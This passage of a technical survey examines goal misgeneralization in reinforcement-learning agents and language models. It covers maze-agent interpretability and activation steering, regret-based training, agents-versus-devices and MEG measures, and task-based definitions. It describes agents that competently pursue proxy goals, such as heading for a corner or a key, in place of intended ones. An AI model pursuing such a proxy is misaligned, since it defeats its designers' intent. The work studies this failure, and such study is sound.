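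Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals depending on context, and that seeing cheese nearby triggers the pursuit of cheese. The first conclusion has better support than the second. An agent whose only goal was to reach the cheese quickly would respond to the number of steps, not the straight-line distance, so an effect of straight-line distance would be good evidence for the second conclusion. But leaving that distance out of the statistical model lowers its accuracy only from 82.4% to 81.7%. When they ran the same analysis on thirteen of the networks, the effect was zero in three and slightly reversed in another. They say they are more cautious about this factor than about the number of steps.

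Mini and colleagues then looked at the activations about halfway through the network, where there are 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers laid out roughly like the maze. In 11 of these channels, the high numbers were where the cheese was, and moved when the cheese moved. They found these channels by eye, so they needed to test whether the network used them.

For the test, they replaced the numbers in the 11 channels with numbers taken from a different maze. If the channels only carry the location of the cheese, the swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. In 200 mazes, the swap changed the agent's most likely move at the decision square 11% of the time when the cheese was in the same place, and 40% of the time when it wasn't. So the channels carry the location of the cheese, and the network acts on it, but the channels also carry something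 else.

### Moving the target

If the network reads the location of the cheese from these channels, writing a false location into them should send the agent there. That stage of the network has 32,768 numbers, and Mini and colleagues changed one of them, in a single channel, to a high positive value. The agent often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

It didn't always work. To measure how well it did, they took the path from the start to each target square and multiplied together the probabilities that the agent would make each correct move. Long paths would do badly on this measure just for being long, so they took the root that corresponds to the number of steps $t$:

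$$P_{\text{path}} = \left( \prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i) \right)^{1/t}.$$

Here $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability that the agent makes the correct move $a_i$ from square $s_i$. In 13 by 13 mazes with no cheese, the average over all target squares was 0.647 when the researchers edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. These are typical probabilities per step, not success rates. An agent with a 65% chance of making the right move at each step has only about a 1% chance of following a ten-step path without deviating, although it could still reach the target after detours.

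The edits worked best for squares near the route to the top right corner and less well farther away. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the researchers hadn't found.

They also tried a cruder edit. They recorded the activations at the start of a maze with and without the cheese, and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting it as the agent moved through the maze made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. They made a top-right vector in a similar way, using a maze whose reachable area they had extended farther up into the corner. Adding this vector drew the agent to the corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the agent away. When they subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector at the same time, they got both effects.

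In most cases, these edits seem to have changed what the agent sees rather than its goal. Mini and colleagues found that subtracting the cheese vector usually has the same effect as removing the cheese from the maze, although not in every maze. The cheese vector from one maze also works in another, but only if the cheese is within about two squares of the same place. We would expect this if the edit hid cheese at a particular location, but not if it made the agent care less about cheese. Similarly, a high activation in the wrong part of a cheese channel may make the network register cheese that isn't there.

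### What "go to the corner" leaves out

This network goes for the cheese in most mazes, and distance helps predict when it will. In the others, it heads toward the top right but often stops short of the corner, which makes sense because the cheese was always somewhere in a five-by-five region during training. Someone who had watched only a few mazes where the agent passed up the cheese might have said that its goal was to reach the corner. That description would have left out the cheese-seeking and been slightly wrong about where the agent goes otherwise.

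This doesn't refute the original result. Langosco and colleagues used the label for the agent whose cheese was always in the corner. Mini and colleagues found that the networks trained on the two smallest regions never went for cheese outside the top right five-by-five region, so the label fits them. Langosco and colleagues wrote only that the agents trained on larger regions used location as a proxy, which is compatible with those agents also using the cheese. The label is misleading when it is used to summarize the whole experiment.

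The network also doesn't clearly meet the 2019 definition of a mesa-optimizer, which requires a search. Mini and colleagues found a representation of the cheese's location that can be edited to send the agent elsewhere. This doesn't show that the network searches, because changing the address would redirect a car's route planner, which does search, and changing where Barnett's lander registers red ground would redirect the lander, which doesn't. To show a search, researchers would have to find alternative routes represented in the network and something that chooses between them. Mini and colleagues didn't look for these, though others later found them to some extent in a network that plays Sokoban. The maze agent does find its way around walls, which the lander couldn't do, so its network must compute something about routes, but how it does so is still unknown.

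### Goals without a required search

The maze network falls between the two definitions. It has more inside it than a behavioral definition requires, and less than the 2019 criterion demands, as far as anyone has shown. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, propose a definition for this middle ground. They count a policy as planning toward internally represented goals if it meets three conditions:

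- It has internal representations of high-level features of its environment that its behavior could influence. They call these features outcomes.
- It has internal representations of predictions about which high-level actions or plans would lead to which outcomes.
- It relies on these representations whenever it acts, and picks the actions that it expects to bring about certain preferred outcomes. Those outcomes are its goals.

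The definition doesn't require a separate objective function or a procedure that generates and scores candidates. A system built from a model of the world and a model of reward could meet it, but so could a single network that had learned all of this implicitly. The definition also allows a system to have several goals at once, which might interact in unfamiliar situations as competing drives do in people. An agent that heads for the cheese when the cheese is near and for the corner otherwise would fit this description of a system with several goals.

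But the definition is still demanding, and the evidence from the maze doesn't meet it. The 11 channels represent where the cheese is, which the mouse can't influence until it eats the cheese. The relevant outcome would be the mouse being at the cheese, and nobody has shown that the network represents that. Mini and colleagues also didn't look for predictions of where a route would lead. They found a represented target that steers behavior, which is useful to know about but makes the network more like the lander than a planner.

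Ngo and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by behavior rather than by this definition, and give the keys and chests as their example. They bring in internal goals to reason about what more capable systems will do. Suppose a policy plans with a learned model of the world and scores its plans with a learned model of reward. If the reward model is wrong, a better world model makes the agent better at getting the wrong thing. A developer who knew only that the agent had gone to the wrong place couldn't tell which of the two models to fix.

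They call it an important open question how far existing networks of this kind plan toward such goals.

### What behavior can show about context

A defender of the behavioral definition can point out that Mini and colleagues discovered the context-dependence before they examined the network's internals. The decision squares, the three distances and the 82.4% all come from watching where the mouse went. The comparison of cheese regions had already suggested that location and cheese both mattered. On this view, "go to the corner" was a poor description because it was based on too few tests, and the remedy was to run more.

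Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran such a test in a simpler version of the cheese game. They kept the walls and the starting square fixed, put the cheese on each of 122 squares in turn, and recorded how well the agent did, which didn't require looking at its activations. They used the results to map where the agent succeeded in getting the cheese and where it failed. They made these maps for agents with different training, and the area where the agent reliably got the cheese grew as the training improved.

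This reply answers the charge that behavioral definitions can only produce crude labels. A behavioral goal can include conditions, such as "the cheese if it is within a certain number of steps, and otherwise the upper right". But each added condition makes the description longer and closer to a restatement of what the agent did, which was the problem with the bottle cap. The description therefore has to predict the agent's behavior in mazes that weren't used to fit it. The three-distance model does, although it was wrong in more than one in six of the mazes that Mini and colleagues held back to test it.

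The agent's behavior also doesn't show whether it has one goal or two. Suppose a mouse gets a little value from being near the top right corner and a fixed bonus for eating the cheese, and cares less about rewards that are farther off. It would also go for nearby cheese and pass up distant cheese. So a single reward function could produce much of the pattern that Mini and colleagues attribute to several goals.

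Examining the network's internals has not yet shown how many goals the agent has. The researchers could suppress the cheese-seeking and strengthen the corner-seeking separately, but if subtracting the cheese vector amounts to hiding the cheese, a mouse with a single reward function would respond in the same way, because it would have no bonus left to collect. The examination did reveal things that no test run could, such as where the network keeps track of the cheese and that it does so in several places at once.

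### Training against the proxy

The behavioral definition is also enough for work on preventing goal misgeneralization. Abdel Sadek and colleagues define the failure as learning a policy that keeps its capabilities in new situations but behaves as if it were pursuing a proxy goal when the proxy and the true goal diverge. They treat a goal as just a reward function. A level distinguishes the two goals if some policy that is optimal for the proxy is not optimal for the true goal. When the cheese is in the corner, no such policy exists, so the level does not distinguish them.

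When distinguishing levels are rare in training, a policy that follows the proxy can lose so little reward that training accepts it. Their remedy relies on regret, which is the gap between the best possible result in a level and the result that the agent gets. If $V(\pi; \theta)$ is the expected return of a policy $\pi$ in a level $\theta$ under the true goal, the regret is

$$G(\pi; \theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi'; \theta) - V(\pi; \theta).$$

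Standard training maximizes average return over a fixed mix of levels. Minimax regret training instead looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret over all mixes. The proof that this prevents the failure assumes that the agent can see which level it is in. Some policy then does as well as possible in every level, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero. If training gets the worst-case regret within $\varepsilon$ of zero, the agent's regret is at most $\varepsilon$ on any mix, including the one it meets after deployment, so it can't lose much by following a proxy.

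The researchers tested this in three small grid games: cheese in the corner, cheese on a dish that can end up elsewhere, and keys and chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%. With standard training, the agents followed the proxy until that share reached about 10% in the corner game and in keys and chests, and about 1% in the dish game. In CoinRun, 2% had been enough to remove most failures, so there seems to be no general threshold.

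All the regret-based methods the researchers tried worked at 1% in the corner game. The most flexible one worked in all three games even at one level in 100,000, but only when the researchers calculated the best possible result in each level and supplied it. Nobody can do that in realistic tasks, so the method has to estimate the best result from what the agent has achieved so far. With this estimate, it did worse than standard training in keys and chests. The agent rarely gets a high score by luck in a level with few chests, so the method underestimated how much better the agent could do there.

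To show that the agents failed because of their goals rather than a lack of skill, Abdel Sadek and colleagues also scored them on the proxy. The agents with standard training did well on the proxy in levels where they did badly on the true goal, which is all that the researchers' definition requires. They write at one point that the agent "internalizes the correct goal", but the theorem limits only how much reward the agent can lose, so it would also hold for an agent that followed a long list of rules.

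### Predicting a preference from its history

Hubinger objected that behavioral definitions do little to help predict what a training process will produce. Brown and Young partly answer this objection in their 2026 maze study, which found consistent preferences between pairs of objects. They define goal misgeneralization by behavior, as the earlier papers do, and tried to predict an agent's preferences from its training history alone.

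Their model gives each feature of an object, such as "red" or "cross", a hidden value. The value of an object is $v = \phi \cdot S w$, where $\phi$ lists the object's features, $w$ holds the hidden values, and the matrix $S$ describes how readily the agents pick up each feature and how often they confuse one with another. Training on a goal object with features $\phi$ changes the hidden values to approximately

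$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \frac{1/\tau - v_{\text{old}}}{\lVert S^{T} \phi \rVert^{2}} \, S^{T} \phi.$$

Training raises the value of the goal object to a fixed level, $1/\tau$, and no further. If the object already had a high value, training adds little.

This explains two things Brown and Young saw in their agents. When they trained an agent on one object and then on another, the agent still valued features of the first, because the second round of training had mostly not changed those values. When the two objects shared a feature, the agent valued the second object's new feature much less than it otherwise would have, because the shared feature had already brought the second object most of the way to the fixed level.

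The model has 57 adjustable parameters for all 298 agents, each of which has 4.8 million parameters. It predicted the preferences of agents trained on two objects after being fitted only to agents trained on one. A version that ignored the order of training did almost as well, so order seems to matter less than the researchers' individual examples suggest.

The model predicts which goals an agent will appear to have, without requiring anyone to find the hidden values inside a network. The model can't be used to determine whether training would produce an optimizer, which was Hubinger's question, but predicting an agent's apparent goals may be more pressing for a designer.

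Brown and Young also found that shape usually mattered more to their agents than color, whereas the agent that chose the gem over the red line had seemed to go by color. The studies used different objects, colors and image sizes, and in the older one the line was invisible half the time, so the results don't necessarily conflict. But Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed, arguing that their many combinations of objects serve a similar purpose to using several seeds. That may work for typical agents, but it wouldn't catch rare ones. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to find a white line, changing only the seed, exactly one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

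## A gridworld calculation: goal-seeker or fixed rule?

To call an agent's behavior goal misgeneralization, researchers have to judge that the agent stayed competent and that it was pursuing a goal. In 2021 Koch and Langosco noticed that a purely behavioral definition can make the competence judgment trivial. If the behavioral objective is defined as whatever perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover, every policy is optimal for its own objective. The warehouse robot that turns in circles then counts as fully competent at turning in circles, and no system's failure can be attributed to a lack of capability.

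Judging competence by the intended objective doesn't help, because every capability failure would then be an objective failure too. The circling robot does badly by that standard, but the objective we would recover from its behavior also differs from the intended one. Koch and Langosco added that anyone who had the recovered objective wouldn't need it, because they would already know what the system does in every situation, and so whether it is safe.

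The repair in the 2022 paper uses a method from Orseau, McGill and Legg's *Agents and Devices* (2018). David Krueger, who joined the project after the first preprint, proposed borrowing the method, and Laurent Orseau ran the calculation for Langosco and colleagues. Under this method, a behavior counts as goal-directed only if descriptions that name a goal predict it better than descriptions that state a fixed rule.

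### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues describe a system as a device by giving the rule that turns its inputs into outputs, and as an agent by giving the function it optimizes. Any system can be described either way, and they ask which description works better.

They take their examples from Dennett. Someone who holds that a falling stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola, while Newton's laws predict the parabola directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it's too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. Their third case is the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which plays at a high level even without the program's usual search through possible moves. A mechanical description would be a huge list of weights, but "it wants to win at Go" is very short. So a system can be an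 agent in this sense without the search that the 2019 criterion requires.

To turn the comparison into numbers, Langosco and colleagues consider a trajectory $\tau$, the record of what a system did in one episode. They define two probabilities for it:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d).$$

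In the agent mixture on the left, $R$ runs over a list of possible reward functions. The prior $\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$ is the weight the observer gives each one before seeing any behavior, and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)$ is the probability that a system pursuing $R$ would produce this trajectory. The device mixture does the same for a list of fixed rules $d$. Each mixture is a weighted average of how well the descriptions on its list predicted the trajectory.

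Definition 2.1 of the paper then has two conditions. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward in the out-of-distribution test environment, and if $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ holds on average for its trajectories there. An observer who starts out undecided between the two kinds of description can also compute the probability that the system is an agent:

$$p(\text{agt} \mid \tau) = \frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) + p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)}.$$

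To infer which objective it has, the observer reweights the list of rewards by how well each one predicted the trajectory:

$$\eta_{\text{agt}}(R \mid \tau) \propto p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R).$$

The list of goals could include a reward for turning in circles, but it would then presumably have to include rewards for zigzags, figures of eight and everything else a robot might do, and each would get very little weight. The rule "always turn left" predicts the robot's circling with a much smaller penalty. The robot therefore counts as a device, and its failure counts as a capability failure rather than goal misgeneralization.

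### The gridworld and its table

Langosco and colleagues tried the definition in a grid of 20 by 20 squares with some walls, where a system can move up, down, left or right. Each agent has the goal of reaching a particular square, with one goal for each accessible square and equal weight on all goals. A device responds only to the type of square directly ahead in the direction of its last move (empty, wall, start or goal), and has one fixed response to each type. All such rules get equal weight. Since real systems make mistakes, both agents and devices take a random action with some probability $\varepsilon$, and the calculation averages over every value of $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1.

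The researchers picked a fixed start and a fixed goal, as if a policy had trained on that one task. They then generated four kinds of trajectory:

- *In-distribution.* The system starts anywhere and takes the shortest path to the fixed goal.
- *Goal misgeneralization.* The goal has moved, but the system still takes the shortest path to where it used to be. This imitates the maze agent that went to the corner.
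- *Capability failure.* The system knows only the path from the fixed start to the fixed goal. It starts somewhere else and moves at random for 50 steps, unless it stumbles on the path, which it then follows.
- *Robust.* The system takes the shortest path to the goal wherever the goal is.

The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each mixture's probability, so a smaller number means a better prediction.

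| Trajectory | Agent mixture | Device mixture | Reported probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The capability failure is the only one that comes out as a device. The last column follows from the other two, so we can check it. A gap of 72 against 69 gives

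$$p(\text{agt} \mid \tau) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{72 - 69}} \approx 0.05.$$

The reported 0.0674 corresponds to a gap of about 2.6, which is compatible with the rounded figures.

The device description doesn't explain the capability failure well, though. Guessing at random among four directions gives any sequence of fifty moves a probability of $4^{-50}$, which has a negative natural logarithm of 69.3. The device mixture did about as well as guessing, and the agent mixture did slightly worse. Orseau and colleagues had found the same for a system that moved at random for 100 steps, with 141.64 for devices and 144.11 for agents, compared with 138.6 for guessing. In such cases, calling the system a "device" means only that no goal fits its behavior.

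A script, not a trained network, produced all of these trajectories. Three of the four kinds are shortest paths to a square, and the agent mixture consists of systems that take shortest paths to squares, so we should expect the method to recognize them. The experiment confirms that the definition separates the cases it was built to separate, but provides no evidence about what networks learn.

Langosco and colleagues write that a useful prior over objectives is generally hard to define, and that the computation quickly becomes intractable in large and complex environments. They didn't apply it to CoinRun or to any of their other trained agents. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later avoided both difficulties by choosing just two reward functions in advance, the intended one and a proxy, but their approach can't test whether a fixed rule would describe the policy better than either reward.

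### Ten steps to the right

To apply the definition to a small example, suppose the grid has no inner walls. A system starts at the left edge of the tenth row, facing right, and takes ten steps to the right. Assume that an agent stops when it reaches its goal.

Every cell ahead of the system was empty, so the only thing that matters about a device is its response to an empty cell. A quarter of the possible rules respond by going right. Such a device makes each of the ten moves with probability $1 - \tfrac{3}{4}\varepsilon$, because even a random action is a step to the right one time in four. Averaging over $\varepsilon$ gives

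$$\int_0^1 \left(1 - \tfrac{3}{4}\varepsilon\right)^{10} d\varepsilon \approx 0.121, \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) \approx \tfrac{1}{4} \times 0.121 \approx 0.030.$$

For an agent, going right is the only best move at every step if its goal is the square where the walk ended or one of the nine squares beyond it. That makes ten goals out of 400:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) \approx \tfrac{10}{400} \times 0.121 \approx 0.003.$$

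Goals in other rows add very little, since an agent heading for one of them would be as likely to move up or down at each step as to continue along the row. The evidence therefore favors the device mixture by about ten to one. If the system had continued to the far wall, only one goal square would still fit, and the ratio would be about 100 to one. Walking farther in a straight line makes the system look less like an agent, which is odd if we expect persistence to be a sign of a goal.

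The observer also couldn't say what the goal was. If we assume the system has a goal, each of the ten squares straight ahead has about a one-in-ten chance of being it.

Suppose the system takes five steps to the right and then five steps up, with nothing in its way. The cell ahead is always empty, so a device that senses only that cell gets no signal to turn, and under every rule at least half of the moves must be random slips. The device mixture gives this walk a probability of about 0.000001. Every move is a good one for an agent whose goal is the final square or a square above it. The agent mixture gives the walk a probability of about 0.0001, so the turn in open space favors the agent by about 100 to one.

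Langosco and colleagues didn't make this calculation for CoinRun, but if the toy case carries over, "always move right" describes a device. The agent that ran past the coin would then fail the second condition of Definition 2.1, even though it is the best-known example in the paper that states the definition. The agent also jumps over obstacles, but "move right, and jump if something is in the way" is still a short rule.

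The inference depends on giving devices a simple description of what is ahead, but the CoinRun agent receives whole images. Suppose a device were a table with a separate entry for every possible image. The agent would almost never receive the same image twice, and with equal weight on all tables, the device mixture would assign equal probability to every action for a new image. Almost any goal that fit the agent's route, including "get to the right", would then be favored over the device mixture. So the formal definition doesn't settle whether CoinRun is a case of goal misgeneralization until someone specifies what input a device receives.

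The result for the maze agent depends less on that choice. The agent has to turn at different places in every new maze to reach the corner, and no rule based only on the next cell could determine which turn leads there.

### Changing what is on the lists

Changing the lists of goals and devices can change whether we classify each walk as goal-seeking or as following a fixed rule. The table uses Langosco and colleagues' choices, "cell ahead" and "any square".

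| Walk | What devices observe | Possible goals | Device mixture | Agent mixture | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten right | Cell ahead | Any square | 0.030 | 0.003 | Device, by 10 to 1 |
| Ten right | Cell ahead | As far right, left, up or down as possible | 0.030 | 0.030 | Tie |
| Ten right | Cell ahead and last move | Four balloons, one of them straight ahead | 0.0035 | 0.023 | Agent, by 6 to 1 |
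| Five right, five up | Cell ahead | Any square | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | Agent, by 100 to 1 |
| Five right, five up | Cell ahead and last move | Any square | 0.00025 | 0.0001 | Device, by 2 to 1 |

The second row is a tie because, if the only goals are the four directions, "it wants to go right" is one of four equally weighted goals, just as "it goes right" is one of four equally weighted responses. The two descriptions are then equivalent, as they nearly are for the thermostat.

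The third row uses the choices that Orseau and colleagues made in 2018. Their grid contained four colored balloons as the only possible goals, so specifying a goal took very little information. A device's move could depend on its last move as well as the cell ahead, which gives 24 situations and $4^{24}$, or more than 100 trillion, different rules. Orseau and colleagues also let a device's randomness vary by situation. This spreads the weight over many devices that act partly at random, so the device mixture predicts a perfectly straight walk less well.

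Memory of the last move also reverses the conclusion about the walk with a turn. A device with that memory can follow the rule "keep going the way you last went", so only the turn has to be a slip.

In an example from Orseau and colleagues, a system heads for the magenta balloon, gives up before reaching it, and goes to the green one instead. If the agents on the list can't switch goals, the device description wins, with 64.5 against 92.1 on the same scale as before. If they can switch occasionally, the agent description of the same trajectory wins with 30.3.

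The paper acknowledges this by calling the result a "subjective" probability that takes the observer's biases and background knowledge into account. It also considers a much more general list containing every computable rule, each weighted by $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the length of its description in bits. Although this list seems less arbitrary, it includes programs that plan toward a goal, so a device description is never longer than the agent description by more than the fixed length of a planning program. A prior that also penalizes slow programs weakens this effect, but it penalizes devices for the time they spend planning and doesn't penalize agents for it, so everything may start to look like an agent. The paper suggests compensating by doubling the penalty on long descriptions of goals. That may be sensible, but it means that a person is adjusting the prior until the classifications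 look right.

### Measuring against chance instead of devices

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes the most developed later measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). Without using devices, MEG measures how much better we can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues some utility function than by assuming that it chooses at random.

Their example is a mouse with cheese on its left or its right. The mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. To predict it, MacDermott and colleagues build a model mouse that gets the cheese equally often and is otherwise as random as possible. The average logarithm of the probability that this model gives to the mouse's actual choice is $0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 \approx -0.50$. For a coin toss it is $\ln \tfrac{1}{2} \approx -0.69$. The score is the difference:

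$$\text{MEG} = -0.50 - (-0.69) = 0.19.$$

A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the same score, because the measure tracks how unlikely the result is to be an accident, whether the mouse gets the cheese or avoids it.

This avoids the awkward choice of devices, but it can't show when a rule would describe behavior better than a goal, which is why Langosco and colleagues wanted devices. For the walk of ten steps right, a utility of 1 for ending on the final square predicts every move perfectly, so the score is the maximum, $10 \ln 4 \approx 13.9$. The earlier comparison, which included rules, favored a device by ten to one for the same walk.

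MEG also depends on the observer's choices. MacDermott and colleagues write that it is "highly dependent" on the variables that the utility function may refer to. If the function may refer to the system's own actions, the collapse problem returns: every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because we can always invent a utility function that rewards exactly what the system does. They avoid this by excluding actions, for example by letting utility depend only on which square the system is in. But if the system's goal depends on a variable nobody thought to include, the score will be misleadingly low.

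In one experiment, they also found that the goal that best predicts behavior isn't always the one that produced it. They computed optimal policies for a small grid with a cliff, widening the goal region from one square to four. The score for the true reward fell as the region grew, since reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence of aiming for it. The score stayed high when a neural network searched for the best-fitting utility function. The policies always went to the nearest goal squares, so their behavior looked like strong pursuit of those squares alone.

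For goal misgeneralization, the most serious limitation is that MEG measures how well a utility function predicts behavior in only one distribution of situations. "Gets the coin" and "goes right" would both predict behavior well in the CoinRun training levels. MacDermott and colleagues cite Langosco and colleagues here and suggest that true goals might be the ones that keep predicting well when the situation changes, but they leave that to future work.

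Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, replace the two mixtures with two ways of generating policies. One is to pick a policy completely at random. The other is to pick a random reward function and then a nearly optimal policy for it. A policy is goal-directed to the extent that the second method is more likely to produce it:

$$G(\pi) = \frac{P(\pi \mid \text{random reward, then optimize})}{P(\pi \mid \text{random policy})}.$$

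Xu and Rivera can train a classifier to estimate the ratio, which makes it easier to compute than the earlier definitions. In random environments with ten states, the most useful clue was whether a policy kept the system in the same state, which random policies do more often. But the score depends on which random rewards we draw. They also use a version that compares rewards concentrated on a few states with rewards spread over many, which measures something different.

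### Is there any way around the choice?

A theorem by McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, suggests that behavior alone will never be enough to tell a goal-seeker from a fixed rule. They model a system purely by its inputs and outputs, and ask for which combinations of a goal and a believed environment its behavior would be optimal. The believed environment needn't be the real one. They prove that every deterministic policy is the *only* optimal policy for at least one such combination. To construct one, they attribute to the system the belief that if it ever deviates from that policy, it can never succeed afterward.

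Simon McGregor also worked on the 2018 paper, and he and his co-authors name its approach as one that has to overcome this result. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), the companion paper with the proofs, goes further and questions whether behavior could distinguish agents from non-agents even in principle.

The theorem is less damaging than it sounds, because Orseau and colleagues can allow a device to be described as an agent as long as that description is penalized. A sensible prior would give hardly any weight to a belief that spells out the system's whole behavior. McGregor and colleagues concede that their framework cannot identify which attributions are better or more natural, and they doubt that the catastrophic belief would ever be a fruitful explanation. The theorem does show, however, that separating agents from devices depends entirely on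 the prior.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, generalize the point by arguing that deciding whether a system is an agent requires first choosing a reference frame, which includes a boundary around the system and a principle for telling meaningful goals from trivial ones. A thermostat stuck at 20 degrees can have the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees. A preference for simple goals would rule that out, but that preference is an extra assumption that doesn't come from the thermostat. They leave open how to choose a frame, but mention predictive power as a possible criterion.

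*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this conclusion makes agency a property of perspective rather than of the system, and proposes looking at how a system processes information instead. This would be similar to the 2019 strategy of looking inside the system, but with a different criterion. *The Veto Variable* (2026) is less critical of this relativity. It treats a measure like MEG as an answer to the worry that goal attribution is mere interpretation, because the measure makes the interpretation explicit and ties it to stated candidates.

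The second response seems right about what a measure can offer. Once we fix the lists, anyone can check that the device mixture gives ten steps right a probability of 0.030. But people who disagree about whether CoinRun shows a misdirected goal may be disagreeing about the lists, and the calculation can't settle that.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. Their most useful objection concerns how finely we describe a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and each added detail creates another candidate goal. The ten squares in the straight-walk example are a mild case of this problem. One of their weaker objections is that in a grid without cheese, random wandering is as good a way of getting cheese as any. But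 MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores zero for a goal it can't affect, which is reasonable here because the mouse's wandering gives no evidence about whether it wants cheese.

### When the tester supplies the goal

More recent experiments on language models mostly avoid the problem of inferring a goal by handing one to the model. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, ask how fully a model uses the abilities it has. Rohin Shah is one of the authors. If $R_\pi$ is the model's return on a task, $R_0$ the return from random actions and $R_c^*$ the best return possible with the model's own level of ability, the measure is

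$$\text{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi] - \mathbb{E}[R_0]}{\mathbb{E}[R_c^*] - \mathbb{E}[R_0]}.$$

They find the best possible return by testing the parts of a task separately. In one task, the model has to build the highest tower it can from two blocks, using noisy measurements of their heights. They first test how accurately the model can measure a block when that is all it has to do, then simulate how good its towers would be if it measured that well every time. They tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025 and found that most performed worse than their abilities allowed, often because the models took too few measurements.

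This answers the collapse problem well because it separates what a system can do from what it does and lets either one be low. But it doesn't show what the system is pursuing instead, which is the question in goal misgeneralization. If we apply the formula to the CoinRun scores that Armstrong and colleagues reported, with their crude baseline in place of random actions and their coin-seeking agent as the best possible, the standard agent scores 0.22 toward the coin. It would get the same score if it had spent the rest of its effort on something other than running right.

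In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, in a gridworld. They gave it the grid as text, instructed it to reach a goal square, and compared its moves with the optimal ones on grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on a fixed direction, as a policy that always moves right would.

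They also included a version of the keys problem. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went toward the key. From those moves alone, an observer couldn't tell whether the model had a small desire for keys or had misread the task.

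For this reason, Arghal and colleagues also trained probes on the model's activations to recover the positions it represented for itself and the goal. The resulting maps were coarse but roughly right, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with them. Researchers can then judge a move by the model's own map, so that a sensible step based on a mistaken map doesn't count as a lack of goal-directedness. Tom Everitt had raised the same difficulty about planners with a bad model of the world. The probes add evidence, but the researchers still had to choose the goal and decide what the probes should look for.

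Better data on behavior wouldn't remove them either. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that a model of the world guides the agent's behavior, which no one has shown for the CoinRun agent. Even with that assumption, they derive limits on how well an observer can predict what the agent will do in a new environment from behavioral data alone. In September 2026, *Math for AI safety* (2026), which invites mathematicians to work on such problems, still listed finding a definition of "goal" precise enough to measure whether an AI system has one.

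## The DeepMind definition, from gridworlds to language models

The agents-and-devices calculation needs a list of possible goals and a list of possible rules, and nobody knows how to write either list for a language model. In 2022, Shah and colleagues at DeepMind published a definition that needs neither. It depends only on which tasks a model performs well, so it applies to anything that learns from data, including systems that never receive a reward.

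### Tasks a model does and tasks it could do

Shah and colleagues describe a learning algorithm as picking a function $f_\theta$ according to how well it scores on the training data, where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers. Two settings of those numbers, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, can score equally well in training and still give different outputs in a new situation. Which one the algorithm reaches depends on its inductive biases and on chance, such as the network's random starting values.

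They then define both capabilities and goals in terms of tasks:

- A model is *capable* of a task in some setting if people could quickly tune it to do the task well there, for example by rewriting its prompt or giving it a little extra training.
- A model's behavior is *consistent with a goal* if it already does the corresponding task well, without any tuning.

The training goals are all the goals consistent with the model's behavior in training, and the test goals are all the goals consistent with its behavior in the new setting. The warehouse robot has at least two training goals, bringing parcels to the table and bringing parcels to the lamp. After someone moves the lamp to the loading dock, the robot brings parcels there, so only the second is also a test goal.

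Let $G_{\text{train}}$ and $G_{\text{test}}$ be these two sets, and let $C_{\text{test}}$ be the set of tasks the model is capable of in the new setting. If the designers intended the goal $g^*$, goal misgeneralization requires

$$g^* \in G_{\text{train}}, \qquad g^* \in C_{\text{test}}, \qquad g^* \notin G_{\text{test}}, \qquad g' \in G_{\text{test}} \text{ for some other goal } g'.$$

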